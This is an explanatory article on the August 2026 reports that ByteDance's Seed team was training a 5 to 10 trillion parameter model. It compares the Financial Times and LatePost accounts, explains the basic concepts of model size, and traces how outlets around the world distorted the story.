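# ByteDance's reported 10-trillion-parameter AI model (August 2026)

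## ByteDance, its Seed team and the terms the report uses

On 7 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was training an AI model with up to 10 trillion parameters, which would make it one of the largest in the world. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the project, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026). ByteDance has not confirmed the figure.

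A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. ByteDance has come closest to publicly discussing the size of its next model in a speech on 3 December 2026 by Zhu Wenjia, a manager in its AI research division, Seed. Zhu said that Seed wanted its next model to have more parameters but gave no number, according to the text of the speech that *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) reproduced.

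### The company and its research division

Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance in 2012 with a friend, Liang Rubo, in a rented apartment in Beijing. Their first success was Toutiao, an app that collects news from many sources. The short-video app Douyin followed in 2016, and TikTok, its sister app for users outside China, came a year later (Gordon, 2025, *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S*). ByteDance is a private company and does not disclose its financial results, so outsiders learn about its plans mostly from occasional speeches, product launches and leaks such as the 10-trillion-parameter figure.

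Liang is now chief executive, but Zhang is still directly involved in the company's AI work. Zhang and Wu Yonghui, who heads Seed, called a meeting of the whole division and explained that ByteDance was pooling the resources of several business units to gain an advantage in computing power and data. Zhang also spoke there against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) gathered these remarks from earlier Chinese reporting, along with one from Liang, who told the company's annual staff meeting on 6 August that its models did not stand out at writing software.

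Seed, which builds the models, has been a separate unit since ByteDance created it. Its head reports directly to the company's top management, and its staff have their own incentive scheme, known as "Doubao shares", according to 邓 and 张 (2026), in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*. Early in 2025 Seed added a group for long-range research, Seed Edge, and exempted it from the targets and performance reviews that apply elsewhere. The official record is thin; 邓 and 张 describe Zhu's December speech as the first time anyone in Seed's management had systematically set out its technical thinking in public.

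### Doubao, Volcano Engine and how much people use them

Doubao is ByteDance's chatbot, released in August 2023, ten months after ChatGPT. Like ChatGPT, it answers questions, searches the web and generates images and video. The name also covers the models behind the chatbot. 杨 (2026) reported in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* that when Seed released its 2.1 series on 23 June 2026, ByteDance put the models into the Doubao app and its coding tool TRAE and offered them to developers through Volcano Engine. Business customers know the same series as Doubao 2.1.

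The Doubao app had passed 200 million daily active users (DAU) by September 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). The research firm QuestMobile put Doubao's monthly users at 419 million for September 2026, counting each person once whether they used the app itself or a small version of it that runs inside another app. 凤凰网科技's *红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包，成为抖音集团第二大应用* (2026), which carried that number, adds that the average user used Doubao 72 times in the month, for a little over two hours in total.

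TechNode (2026) reported that Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May, also citing QuestMobile. That survey covered standalone AI apps, so the gap between the May and September figures may reflect differences in method as well as growth. In the same survey, Alibaba's Qwen app had 167 million users and DeepSeek's had 130 million. Some August coverage of the 10-trillion-parameter model gave Doubao 324 million users, which is probably an older count.

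Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud computing business. It rents computing power to other companies and sells them access to the Doubao models, charging by the token. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model might treat "cat" as one token and split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", though the split varies by model.

In June 2026 Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, said that the Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day (TMTPost, *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion*, 2026). The figure was just over 100 trillion in March (CnTechPost, *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up*, 2026) and, according to a ByteDance executive, a little more than 30 trillion in September 2025, so daily usage grew roughly sixfold in nine months.

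Some of that traffic comes from ByteDance's own products rather than sales to other businesses. 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) gives 1,944 trillion tokens as the 2025 total for language models on China's public clouds, with 49.5% of it on Volcano Engine. That share is about 960 trillion tokens for the year, or 2.6 trillion a day, when the Doubao models were already handling between 12.7 trillion and 30 trillion a day. If the two counts use the same definitions, most of the traffic came from ByteDance's own products.

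Daily token volume measures how much text finished models process for users and customers. A model's size and the amount of text used to train it cannot be inferred from this number. Small models often handle heavy traffic because they are cheaper to run.

### Parameters and the two stages of training

Parameters are easiest to see in a model small enough to write down. Suppose an estate agent predicts the price of a flat with the rule

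price = a × floor area + b

This model has two parameters, a and b. With a set at 4,000 and b at 20,000, the model predicts a price of 220,000 for a flat of 50 square metres. If the flat sold for 240,000, the agent can raise a or b a little, try the next sale, and continue until the predictions fit the records reasonably well, a process called training. A large language model works on the same principle, but its inputs are tokens, its output is a prediction about the next token, and a computer automatically adjusts its billions or trillions of parameters. None of these parameters has a plain meaning like "price per square metre".

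Pre-training is the first and longest stage. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model and has it predict each token from the ones before. Take a document with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". After "is", the model assigns a probability to every token it knows. If "Paris" gets a probability p, the penalty for that prediction is

loss = −ln p

so a probability of 0.2 costs about 1.6 and a probability of 0.5 only about 0.7. The training software works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves them all very slightly, and goes on to the next stretch of text. It does this across trillions of tokens. Developers watch the average loss as their main gauge of progress, and Zhu mentioned it in December, saying that the pre-training loss of Seed's internal models had come down fairly quickly in 2026. 王's transcript has no values for it.

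Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text and not much else. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of quiz questions are common in its training data.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as several thousand questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the software adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that score well. For a programming task, the score can be whether the code passes its tests. The Financial Times's sources said ByteDance's large model was in pre-training, so by their account no usable product existed in August.

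Seed's own structure follows this division of labour. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026), Seed created four new departments in August 2026. One is for pre-training data, one is called Horizon RL (RL usually stands for reinforcement learning), and two are for the post-training of products. Of these two, one works on consumer conversation and the other on business uses and agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The lower figure in the article's title comes from the Chinese business outlet LatePost, which reported a model with more than 5 trillion parameters the evening before the Financial Times published.

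### Total and active parameters

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in every prediction. Many large language models instead use a mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into parallel blocks called experts. A small component called the router selects a few experts for each token, and the rest stay idle for that token.

A model might have 20 billion parameters that every token uses, plus 64 experts of 10 billion parameters each, from which the router selects two for each token. The model has 20 + 64 × 10 = 660 billion parameters in total, but uses only 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 billion, about 6%, for any one token. (In practice, each layer has its own experts and the selection is made separately in each layer, but the arithmetic is similar.) The total count determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may select any expert for the next token, while the active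 count determines most of the computation per token. Two models with the same total can therefore cost very different amounts to train and run.

ByteDance's Seed team has already built a system, MegaScale-MoE, to train mixture-of-experts models at production scale, and Zhu listed it among the division's achievements in the speech. The 10-trillion model is quite likely to be a mixture of experts too, but the published accounts give only the 10-trillion figure, not the number of active parameters.

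### Closed and open-weight models

A model's parameters are also called its weights. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it and train it further. News reports often call such models "open-source", although strictly that term implies more, such as releasing the training code. A closed model stays on its maker's servers, and customers can use it only through an app or a paid connection.

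ByteDance has examples of each. In 2025 it released the weights of Seed-OSS, which a hospital or university could install on its own machines without asking ByteDance for anything. To use Doubao 2.1 Pro, the hospital has to send its text to Volcano Engine. At the prices ByteDance announced in June, it would pay 6 yuan per million tokens sent and 30 yuan per million received.

ByteDance keeps most of its language models closed, with Seed-OSS the exception, whereas Chinese competitors such as Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Moonshot AI have published many of theirs. Anyone can count the parameters of a model they have downloaded, but only the company that made a closed model knows its size for certain. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, do not publish the sizes of their main models, as 中财网 pointed out in *字节跳动10万亿参数AI曝光 规模接近Mythos* (2026), its account of the Financial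 Times story. If ByteDance keeps the new model closed too, outsiders may never be able to check the 10-trillion figure directly.

### The models that serve as yardsticks

Coverage of the story measured ByteDance's project against four existing models:

- Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most advanced model in August 2026, open only to organisations that had been through an approval process, and industry estimates put it at about 8 trillion parameters.
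- Fable 5, also from Anthropic, is smaller on the same estimates, at about 5 trillion.
- Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, was the largest model that any Chinese company had released by then, with 2.8 trillion.
- Qwen 3.8-Max is a model from the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, a little smaller than K3 at 2.4 trillion.

All four comparisons date from August. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and Moonshot has released a newer one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 12 November, ByteDance added K3.1 Pro and several other outside models to Doubao Work, its AI office assistant, alongside its own Doubao 2.1, as 李 (2026) reported in *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*.

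## What the Financial Times and LatePost reported

LatePost and the Financial Times published their reports on 6 and 7 August 2026. Both relied on unnamed sources, and their accounts differ on the model's size and whether ByteDance had started training it.

### LatePost: more than 5 trillion parameters, under discussion

In *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响*, 陈 and 高 (2026) reported for LatePost that ByteDance was "discussing" training a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. They called it the largest known model in China, larger than Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max. They cautioned that the plan was at an early stage and that ByteDance might never release the model. The financial news site Wallstreetcn ran the same text, time-stamped 20:52, under 晚点LatePost's headline *大力出奇迹”！报道：字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，争取领先位置*.

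LatePost said little about its sources for the model's size. 陈 and 高 introduced the figure of 5 trillion with a stock phrase meaning "has exclusively learned", without saying how many sources they had or what positions those sources held. For the background, they cited "several people at ByteDance", who said that many Seed teams had spent the first half of the year questioning their own work. 陈 and 高 gave this as one reason for the plan, which one person close to Seed compared to a gamble. LatePost therefore had sources inside the company, but readers cannot tell how many of them supported the figure. It does seem to be LatePost's own reporting, because 陈 and 高 credited another outlet, The Information, for one of Zhang Yiming's remarks.

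LatePost also reported that Xiang Liang, the head of Seed Foundation, would lead the project and work with Shen Ke, who is responsible for the pre-training data of Seed's language models. Both men previously worked on search, advertising and recommendation at ByteDance. Xiang, who has a doctorate from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, joined in 2016 and ran a machine-learning platform team before he moved to the Doubao models. Shen joined after graduating from Tsinghua University in 2018. 智东西 repeated both names the next day and credited LatePost. No outlet appears to have confirmed them independently.

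"Discussing" may be too weak a word for what the rest of the article describes. 陈 and 高 wrote that Seed was already reorganising, dividing up responsibilities and allocating resources for the new model. This goes beyond talk, although training need not have started. The reporters used the future tense for Xiang's role, which suggests they believed the main work still lay ahead.

Seed had reportedly completed the reorganisation by 20 August, which supports that part of LatePost's report. In the internal announcement, quoted in 钛媒体's November commentary *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, ByteDance said it aimed to merge similar work and reduce overlap. The heads of the four new departments report directly to Wu Yonghui. This suggests that LatePost was well informed about Seed's organisation, but it is weaker evidence for the reported parameter count, since a company might merge overlapping teams whatever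 size of model it planned. In its report on the restructuring, TechNode still described the 5-trillion plan as early and not officially announced.

### The Financial Times: up to 10 trillion, in pre-training

The Financial Times article, "ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic's Mythos", is paywalled, so most people know it through summaries. OODA Loop's summary, which has the same title, is closest to the original wording and appears to reproduce the opening paragraphs. Reuters and several Chinese outlets covered more of the article in their own words.

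The Financial Times reported that ByteDance was at an early stage of training a model with "as many as 10tn parameters", citing three people with knowledge of the matter. It cited only one of them for the claim that the model was in pre-training. This person said that pre-training typically takes three to six months and that ByteDance would then fine-tune the model and release it "if all goes well". The newspaper also reported that ByteDance would settle the exact size later. OODA Loop's text gives no separate source for that claim, while 智东西 credited it to the same person.

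凤凰网科技's Chinese summary omitted some of this detail. It attributed the pre-training claim to "知情人士", which can mean one informed person or several, because Chinese nouns do not usually mark number. Someone who read only that summary could easily conclude that all three people had described the pre-training stage.

Three sources are stronger evidence than one, but they may not be independent. If all three saw the same internal presentation, they would all repeat any mistake in its figure. "People with knowledge of the matter" is also broader than LatePost's "people at ByteDance", since it could include employees, suppliers or investors.

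"As many as 10tn" is an upper limit, so a model with 6 trillion parameters would also fit the description. The period of three to six months is how long pre-training usually takes, not a schedule for this model, and the summaries give no starting date from which to work one out.

The comparison with Anthropic is also hedged. Palyekar (2026), the first short Reuters item on the story, gave no parameter count and reported only that the model "could approach the size" of Mythos. The Financial Times cited an estimate of 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5, and 智东西 pointed out that a 10-trillion-parameter model would be a quarter larger than that. The Financial Times may have considered the estimate too rough for the difference to matter, or it may have expected ByteDance's model to end up with fewer than 10 trillion parameters.

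According to 智东西, the Financial Times also cited industry insiders who said that several Chinese laboratories were training models about the size of Fable 5, roughly 5 trillion parameters. If ByteDance's model were just above LatePost's minimum, it would be similar in size to these models. At 10 trillion parameters, it would be about twice as large. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *From TikTok to Frontier AI* cites the Financial Times as reporting that Seed has about 2,000 people in China and abroad.

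### Attempts to confirm the reports

Reuters asked ByteDance for comment and received no immediate reply. It also could not immediately verify the Financial Times's account, Palyekar wrote in the longer version of the Reuters story. A news agency following up another outlet's exclusive has only a few hours to check it before publishing. Just before midnight on 7 August, 智东西 wrote that ByteDance had still not responded.

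This silence is weak evidence for or against the figure. Companies often decline to discuss unreleased products, and ByteDance had little reason to correct a rumour that made its plans look ambitious. If the figure was right, confirming it would have given competitors useful information.

There is no sign of a direct reply since then. In November, *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争，但追平前沿最早要到 2029 年* (杨, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg account of remarks Zhang Yiming made to the company's AI staff. Zhang expected ByteDance to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, but 杨's summary does not mention the size of the next model. A week later, more than three months after the original report, 钛媒体 still attributed the 10-trillion figure to foreign media in its commentary and had evidently found no Chinese source with independent knowledge of it.

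Zhu Wenjia's December speech came closer, but accounts differ on how much larger Seed wants its next model to be. 邓 and 张 summarised Zhu as saying that the parameter count should be "significantly" larger, whereas the text that 王 reproduced has only "larger". Zhu also said that Seed had continued to explore training at a larger scale during 2026. These remarks are on-the-record support for the direction of both August reports, but they don't help to choose between them, because a model of either 6 trillion or 10 trillion parameters could fit Zhu's description.

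### Whether the two reports agree

On size the reports are compatible. LatePost gave a minimum and the Financial Times a maximum, so if N is the final number of parameters, both are right whenever

5 trillion < N ≤ 10 trillion

A model with 8 trillion parameters, for example, would fit both reports and be 2.9 times the size of Kimi K3. But the two sets of sources probably meant different numbers, because a reporter who had heard "up to 10 trillion" would be unlikely to write "more than 5 trillion".

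A detail in LatePost's article suggests that its own figure was cautious. 陈 and 高 wrote that ByteDance wanted to raise the parameter count to several times that of its peers in a single step. Ten trillion parameters would fit that description better than five trillion. It is 3.6 times Kimi K3's count and 4.2 times Qwen 3.8-Max's, while five trillion is only 1.8 and 2.1 times. This is not conclusive, because "peers" might include older models such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters according to Palyekar. Five trillion is about three times that.

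The conflict over the model's status is harder to resolve. If ByteDance was only discussing a model on Thursday evening, it could not have been partway through training it on Friday. Either the two outlets were describing different things or one of them was mistaken. Neither has publicly reconciled the accounts, but there are several possible ways to reconcile them.

ByteDance might have been working on two models, one with 10 trillion parameters already in training and another with more than 5 trillion under discussion. Developers do build models in more than one size, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But ByteDance would have needed enough chips, data and engineers for both projects, and LatePost would have had to miss the larger model while calling the smaller one the largest known in China. LatePost's other reporting also counts against this explanation. 陈 and 高 wrote that senior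 managers were trying to stop having several Seed teams compete on the same problem, and 钛媒体 later cited LatePost as reporting that ByteDance's computing reserves could no longer easily support several lines of development at once.

Another possibility is that one report was wrong about the stage. The Financial Times might have mistaken a planned run for one that had begun, but the mistake would have to extend beyond the one person who mentioned pre-training, since the newspaper attributed the "early stage of training" to all three. Alternatively, LatePost's sources might have known about the planning but not about the start of the run. LatePost would then have had old information on the central point of an article that was otherwise very current. 陈 and 高 described a company meeting held that same day and a Seed meeting from two weeks before, and they knew who would lead the project. Still,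 people who know who leads a project do not always know whether a training run has begun.

The explanation that requires the fewest mistakes is that both outlets described one project and their sources meant different things by "training". Before committing its chips to a very large run, a developer normally trains smaller versions to test the data and the design. An engineer might reasonably call that work the start of pre-training, while a manager might say that the full-sized model is still under discussion. This explanation fits well with the Financial Times's statement that ByteDance had yet to settle the exact size, and with LatePost's description of a team being reorganised around a model that might never appear. However, no source in either report mentions trial runs. If the explanation is right, then despite the headlines, ByteDance had not yet begun to train a model with 10 trillion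 parameters in August.

Later writers often assumed that the two reports described a single project, without explaining the difference between them. AI商业评论's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026) describes a 10-trillion-parameter model in early pre-training under Xiang Liang, in a passage that begins by citing the Financial Times. The size and stage come from the Financial Times, but Xiang's name comes from LatePost, which had connected Xiang only with a plan for a model of more than 5 trillion parameters.

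## How outlets around the world carried the story

Most articles about ByteDance's model are based on a Reuters summary of the Financial Times report, sent to Reuters subscribers on 7 August. News outlets pay Reuters to reprint or adapt its stories. Because the Financial Times article was paywalled, many readers read only Reuters's account.

Palyekar's first item for Reuters was two sentences long. Palyekar's longer version added the figure of "as many as 10 trillion parameters", a definition of a parameter and the comparison with Kimi K3. It also named DeepSeek's V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, as the largest Chinese models before K3.

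Reuters did not mention that the Financial Times had three sources, that ByteDance would decide the model's exact size later, or that a release depended on training going well. Outlets that worked only from Reuters could not report these details.

Dozens of articles repeated the 10-trillion-parameter figure, but its only sources are still the three people who spoke to the Financial Times. A reprint of a Reuters report gives readers no further reason to believe the figure, because the outlet would publish the same words if the figure were wrong.

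### Following the copies

Some outlets hardly changed the Reuters text. *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale*, in the English edition of the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, is the longer Reuters story word for word under a new headline. The Thai news agency InfoQuest translated and shortened that story for RYT9's *ByteDance เร่งพัฒนาโมเดล AI ยักษ์*.

Other copies are harder to recognise. The Chinese financial site 中财网 credited only the Financial Times, but its article includes the sentence about LongCat-2.0 and V4-Pro and a definition of parameters that closely follows Reuters. 凤凰网科技, which had summarised the Financial Times article itself half an hour earlier, has neither, so 中财网 almost certainly worked from Reuters. The two Chinese articles and the Reuters story all rely on the same three people, so they are not separate confirmations.

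In India, Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* mostly paraphrases Reuters. It also reports that the final size was still undecided and that several Chinese labs were working on models of about 5 trillion parameters. Both points come from the Financial Times and are missing from Reuters, so the writer must have seen the original article or another summary of it.

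Fewer outlets copied LatePost's report. IT Home's *国内已知最大规模！消息称字节跳动正讨论训练超5万亿参数模型* (2026) appeared within an hour of it on 6 August, and DoNews's *字节跳动拟训练5万亿参数大模型，国内规模之最* (2026) a few minutes later. DoNews discloses in a note under its item that an AI model wrote it automatically, and one of the item's Chinese sentences contains the English word "surpass". Two weeks later, TechNode's report on Seed's reorganisation credited IT Home and gave only LatePost's figure of 5 trillion. English-speaking readers could therefore come across either figure.

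In the longest chain of retellings, the European technology site The Next Web retold the Financial Times story as *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*. The discussion site Slashdot picked it up under the same headline, and a note-taking service then published a summary of the Slashdot post. That summary was the fourth retelling of what the Financial Times's three sources had said.

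### Lost hedges

Some headlines dropped the "as many as" before 10 trillion. Free Press Journal and 凤凰网科技 put a plain 10 trillion in the headline but kept the limit in the article. Some other articles changed the wording in the text too. The Next Web wrote "around 10 trillion", and the summary of the Slashdot post has "approximately". iPhone in Canada's *ByteDance Is Training a Massive AI Model to Rival Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) first describes a model that "could approach" 10 trillion parameters and, a paragraph later, what it takes to build one with "nearly" that many. Unlike the original wording, these phrases don't allow for a much smaller model.

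DoNews lost two hedges in one headline. LatePost's "discussing" became 拟, meaning "plans to", and "more than 5 trillion" became 5 trillion.

RYT9 and 中财网 dropped Reuters's statement that it could not immediately verify the report. Free Press Journal kept the statement but attributed it to the wrong organisation, writing that "the report" could not independently verify the details. The report is the Financial Times's, so a reader would conclude that the Financial Times doubted its own story.

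### Size becomes ability

The Financial Times compared ByteDance's model with Anthropic's Mythos by size, and Reuters added that parameter counts do not necessarily measure capability. Many headlines compared the models' capabilities instead. Free Press Journal and iPhone in Canada used "to Rival", and RYT9 wrote in its Thai headline that the new model was stepping up to challenge Mythos. 凤凰网科技 used 堪比 ("comparable to") in its headline to compare the model with Anthropic's most advanced system, although the article's first sentence is about size.

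In Italy, the headline of *TikTok, la super sfida di ByteDance* (Conti, 2026) describes ByteDance's model as "similar" to Mythos. The line below it narrows the comparison to size, where the model could rival those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Even that goes beyond the evidence, because the estimates Reuters relayed were only for Anthropic's models.

iPhone in Canada went further in its text, where the parameter count became the "raw computational power" of Mythos. A parameter count is not a measure of computing power. Russia's SecurityLab, in *Китайский ответ Западу* (2026), announced "the biggest brain in history" three days after the original story. The Financial Times had described only one of the largest models in the world.

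The change also affected how outlets described ByteDance's own behaviour. The Next Web wrote that the company "is not hiding" what it wants such a large model for, but ByteDance had not commented publicly on the model. Newsquawk's *ByteDance is targeting a mega AI model nearing Anthropic's Mythos*, written for financial traders, treated the story as a "capability claim" and warned about "self-described parity" with Western models. The warning is sensible in general, but the only claim here was about the model's size, and it came from unnamed people.

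### Wrong numbers and dates

The largest numerical error was in the headline of 智东西's article, which gave the model 10亿 parameters, or 1 billion. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands. The character 万 means ten thousand and 亿 means a hundred million, so

10万亿 = 10 × 10⁴ × 10⁸ = 10¹³, or 10 trillion

10亿 = 10 × 10⁸ = 10⁹, or 1 billion

One headline left out a character and so gave a parameter count 10,000 times too small. The mistake probably misled few people, since the same headline suggested that the model might be larger than Mythos 5, and the article has the correct figure.

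Three outlets made a less obvious error about the three to six months that pre-training typically takes. 智东西 reported this as the length of ByteDance's own run. 中财网 worded it so that the three to six months also covered fine-tuning and release. AI商业评论 called it the expected length of the "complete cycle" and asked whether ByteDance could release the model at the end of it. Readers of the last two could easily have expected a finished product by February 2027, a date no source had given.

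### Merged sources and added details

Leiphone's *赌注十万亿* (2026) credits the Financial Times with reporting that ByteDance was "discussing" a 10-trillion-parameter model under Xiang Liang and Shen Ke, which it might never release. Apart from the number, nearly all of these details come from LatePost. Combining the two reports produces a claim that neither outlet made and obscures their disagreement, which 智东西 had pointed out in its opening paragraph.

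As the story spread, outlets changed the attribution of the remark that the plan was "like a gamble", making one person's opinion look more like a general view. LatePost attributed it to one person close to Seed. IT Home described that person as one of several ByteDance employees, and AI商业评论 attributed the remark to "voices in the industry".

AI商业评论 also added descriptive detail. Its article opens with Zhang Yiming addressing about 2,000 Seed researchers at the July meeting, some sighing with relief and others clenching their fists, but names no witness. The Financial Times gives the same figure for the whole division, so the article's attendance figure may be the division's headcount.

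Some accounts also say that ByteDance is using 30,000 GPUs (the main processors used in AI training) and that the model is a mixture of experts. Neither detail appears in the Reuters items or in the summaries of the Financial Times article by 凤凰网科技 and 智东西, and neither has a traceable source. They may have come from background material about other models, though this is only a guess. The Next Web mentioned that Moonshot had reportedly used 20,000 Nvidia chips to train Kimi K3, and Leiphone discussed the general difficulty of training mixture-of-experts models on tens of thousands of GPUs. Both details are best ignored as evidence about ByteDance's model.

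### The gap with America and the gap within China

English-language outlets mostly presented the project as part of a contest with the United States. Free Press Journal put the "US-China AI race" in its summary line, and iPhone in Canada wrote about American restrictions on chip exports. The Next Web described a rivalry that both governments see in national terms. SecurityLab, writing in Russian, similarly called the model China's answer to the West in its headline.

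Several Chinese outlets focused more on why ByteDance needed such a model. LatePost began its explanation by saying that ByteDance's Seed 2.0 had met a muted response in February, while GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and later Kimi K3 were praised for coming close to the best American models. Leiphone opened with a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that put Kimi K3 second and ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro 21st, and asked why a company with so much money, talent, computing power and data could not keep up.

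The two groups of outlets also described different trends in the gap with foreign competitors. 凤凰网科技, following the Financial Times, wrote that Chinese companies were continuing to narrow the gap with the top American labs. AI商业评论 quoted ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, as telling staff that the company's gap with leading foreign language models had widened somewhat. Both can be true, since the first statement is about Chinese companies as a group and the second is about ByteDance.

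Nationality explains only part of the difference. 中财网 is Chinese, but its article doesn't mention a gamble or Seed's troubles, because Reuters didn't mention them either. The outlets that wrote about Seed's weakness had usually read LatePost. 智东西 had read both reports but was more hopeful. It argued that restrictions on Anthropic's models and safety problems at OpenAI had given Chinese developers a rare opening, and it quoted X users, one of whom thought progress like Kimi K3's would force everyone else to speed up.

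By December, Seed's managers had spoken publicly about their strategy, and the emphasis of the coverage had shifted again. *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips*, from the Shanghai financial news group Yicai Global, presented ByteDance as choosing independence over shortcuts. However, the models in the headline are from the Seed-OSS series, and the article does not connect them with the 10-trillion-parameter project.

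### Commentary

The Next Web accepted that data and training methods often matter as much as size, but argued that committing the computing power for such a model was "a declaration in its own right". If LatePost was right that ByteDance was still discussing its plan, the company had not yet committed that computing power. "Declaration" is also an odd word for a plan that the public learned of only through a leak.

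Entrepreneur Asia Pacific was more cautious. It said any comparison of performance was premature because the model had not finished training and nobody had tested it. It also argued that ByteDance's harder task would be to turn size into comparable intelligence.

Leiphone presented the large model and Zhang's refusal to distil as parts of one long-term strategy. It argued that a company that trains from scratch has to learn how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, and that this skill would be a lasting advantage over competitors that copy. The skill could remain useful even if the model disappoints. But LatePost's sources said that, after a poor half-year, Seed was considering a jump in size because catching up at the existing scale looked unpromising.

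AI商业评论, in an article published by TMTPost, was the most sceptical. It asked where ByteDance would find enough training data and warned that without good data and methods, the company might produce only "a more expensive dunce". It also doubted that ByteDance had time, since competitors could win over users while it worked. This doubt relied on a schedule that AI商业评论 got by misreading the three to six months, though its question about data does not depend on the schedule. It guessed that the answer might not be clear until 2027.

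## What ten trillion parameters would and would not mean

Journalists have compared ByteDance's model with models from Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meituan and Anthropic. The first four companies have published their models' sizes, but Anthropic has not, so the figures for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are outsiders' estimates.

Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives K3's total as 2.8 trillion parameters. Of these, 104 billion are active for any one token, according to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, a summary of the later technical report. The table below also includes K3's predecessor K2, with figures from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), and Grok 5, which Elon Musk announced in late 2025 and was still promising in November 2026. Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*.

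| Model (developer) | Total parameters | Active per token | Basis of the total | 10 trillion is | 5 trillion is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | about 8 trillion | – | estimate | 1.25 times as many | 0.6 times |
| Grok 5 (xAI) | 6 trillion | – | announced plan | 1.7 times | 0.8 times |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | about 5 trillion | – | estimate | 2.0 times | 1.0 times |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | published | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
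| Qwen 3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | – | published | 4.2 times | 2.1 times |
| V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | published | 6.3 times | 3.1 times |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | 1.6 trillion | – | published | 6.3 times | 3.1 times |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 1.0 trillion | 32 billion | published | 10 times | 5 times |

Even at LatePost's minimum of 5 trillion parameters, ByteDance's model would be larger than every Chinese model in the table. The table omits a figure of 14 trillion for an unreleased Anthropic model because that number comes from an unverified leak in November.

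### Where the Anthropic estimates come from

The Financial Times attributed the figures of 8 trillion and 5 trillion to industry estimates. Neither the summaries of its article nor the Reuters story says who made the estimates or how.

The two estimates also conflict with Anthropic's own description. Its launch announcement of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with the safeguards lifted in some areas. According to a footnote, the safeguards distinguish the two models and are the reason they have different names. Those safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If anything, the classifiers would add parameters to Fable 5, which has the lower estimate. So 8 trillion and 5 trillion cannot both be right, and the pair is not an example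 of a developer building one model in two sizes.

The higher figure may have begun as an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April at more than twice the price of Mythos 5, but this is only a guess. An even higher figure was already circulating in March, when the website Geeky Gadgets credited a "Claude Mythos 5" with 10 trillion parameters. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* pointed out that no announcement or technical paper from Anthropic supported that figure.

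If the Financial Times's figures describe a single model, a 10-trillion-parameter ByteDance model could be a quarter larger than Anthropic's or twice its size.

### Estimating the size of a closed model

The programmer Simon Willison spent the day of Fable 5's release testing it and concluded that it was large, perhaps the largest from any company (*Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, 2026). He based this on the model's speed, its price and how much it knew, and described such evidence as "tea-leaves". More systematic estimates use the same clues.

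A larger model usually costs more to run, because the chips have to read more parameters from memory and do more arithmetic for each token. An analyst can estimate the computation per token by subtracting an assumed profit from the price per token and dividing the result by the assumed cost of running a chip. That gives the number of active parameters, but estimating the total also requires assuming what share of the parameters is active. For a model with 300 billion active parameters, the total is roughly 8 trillion if the active share is about 1 in 27, as in K3, and 2.4 trillion if it is 1 in 8.

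The same model can also be sold at different prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a standard price of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, and a fast mode that costs twice as much and runs up to 2.5 times as fast. The previous model, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the cut came from a smaller model, better chips or a lower profit margin.

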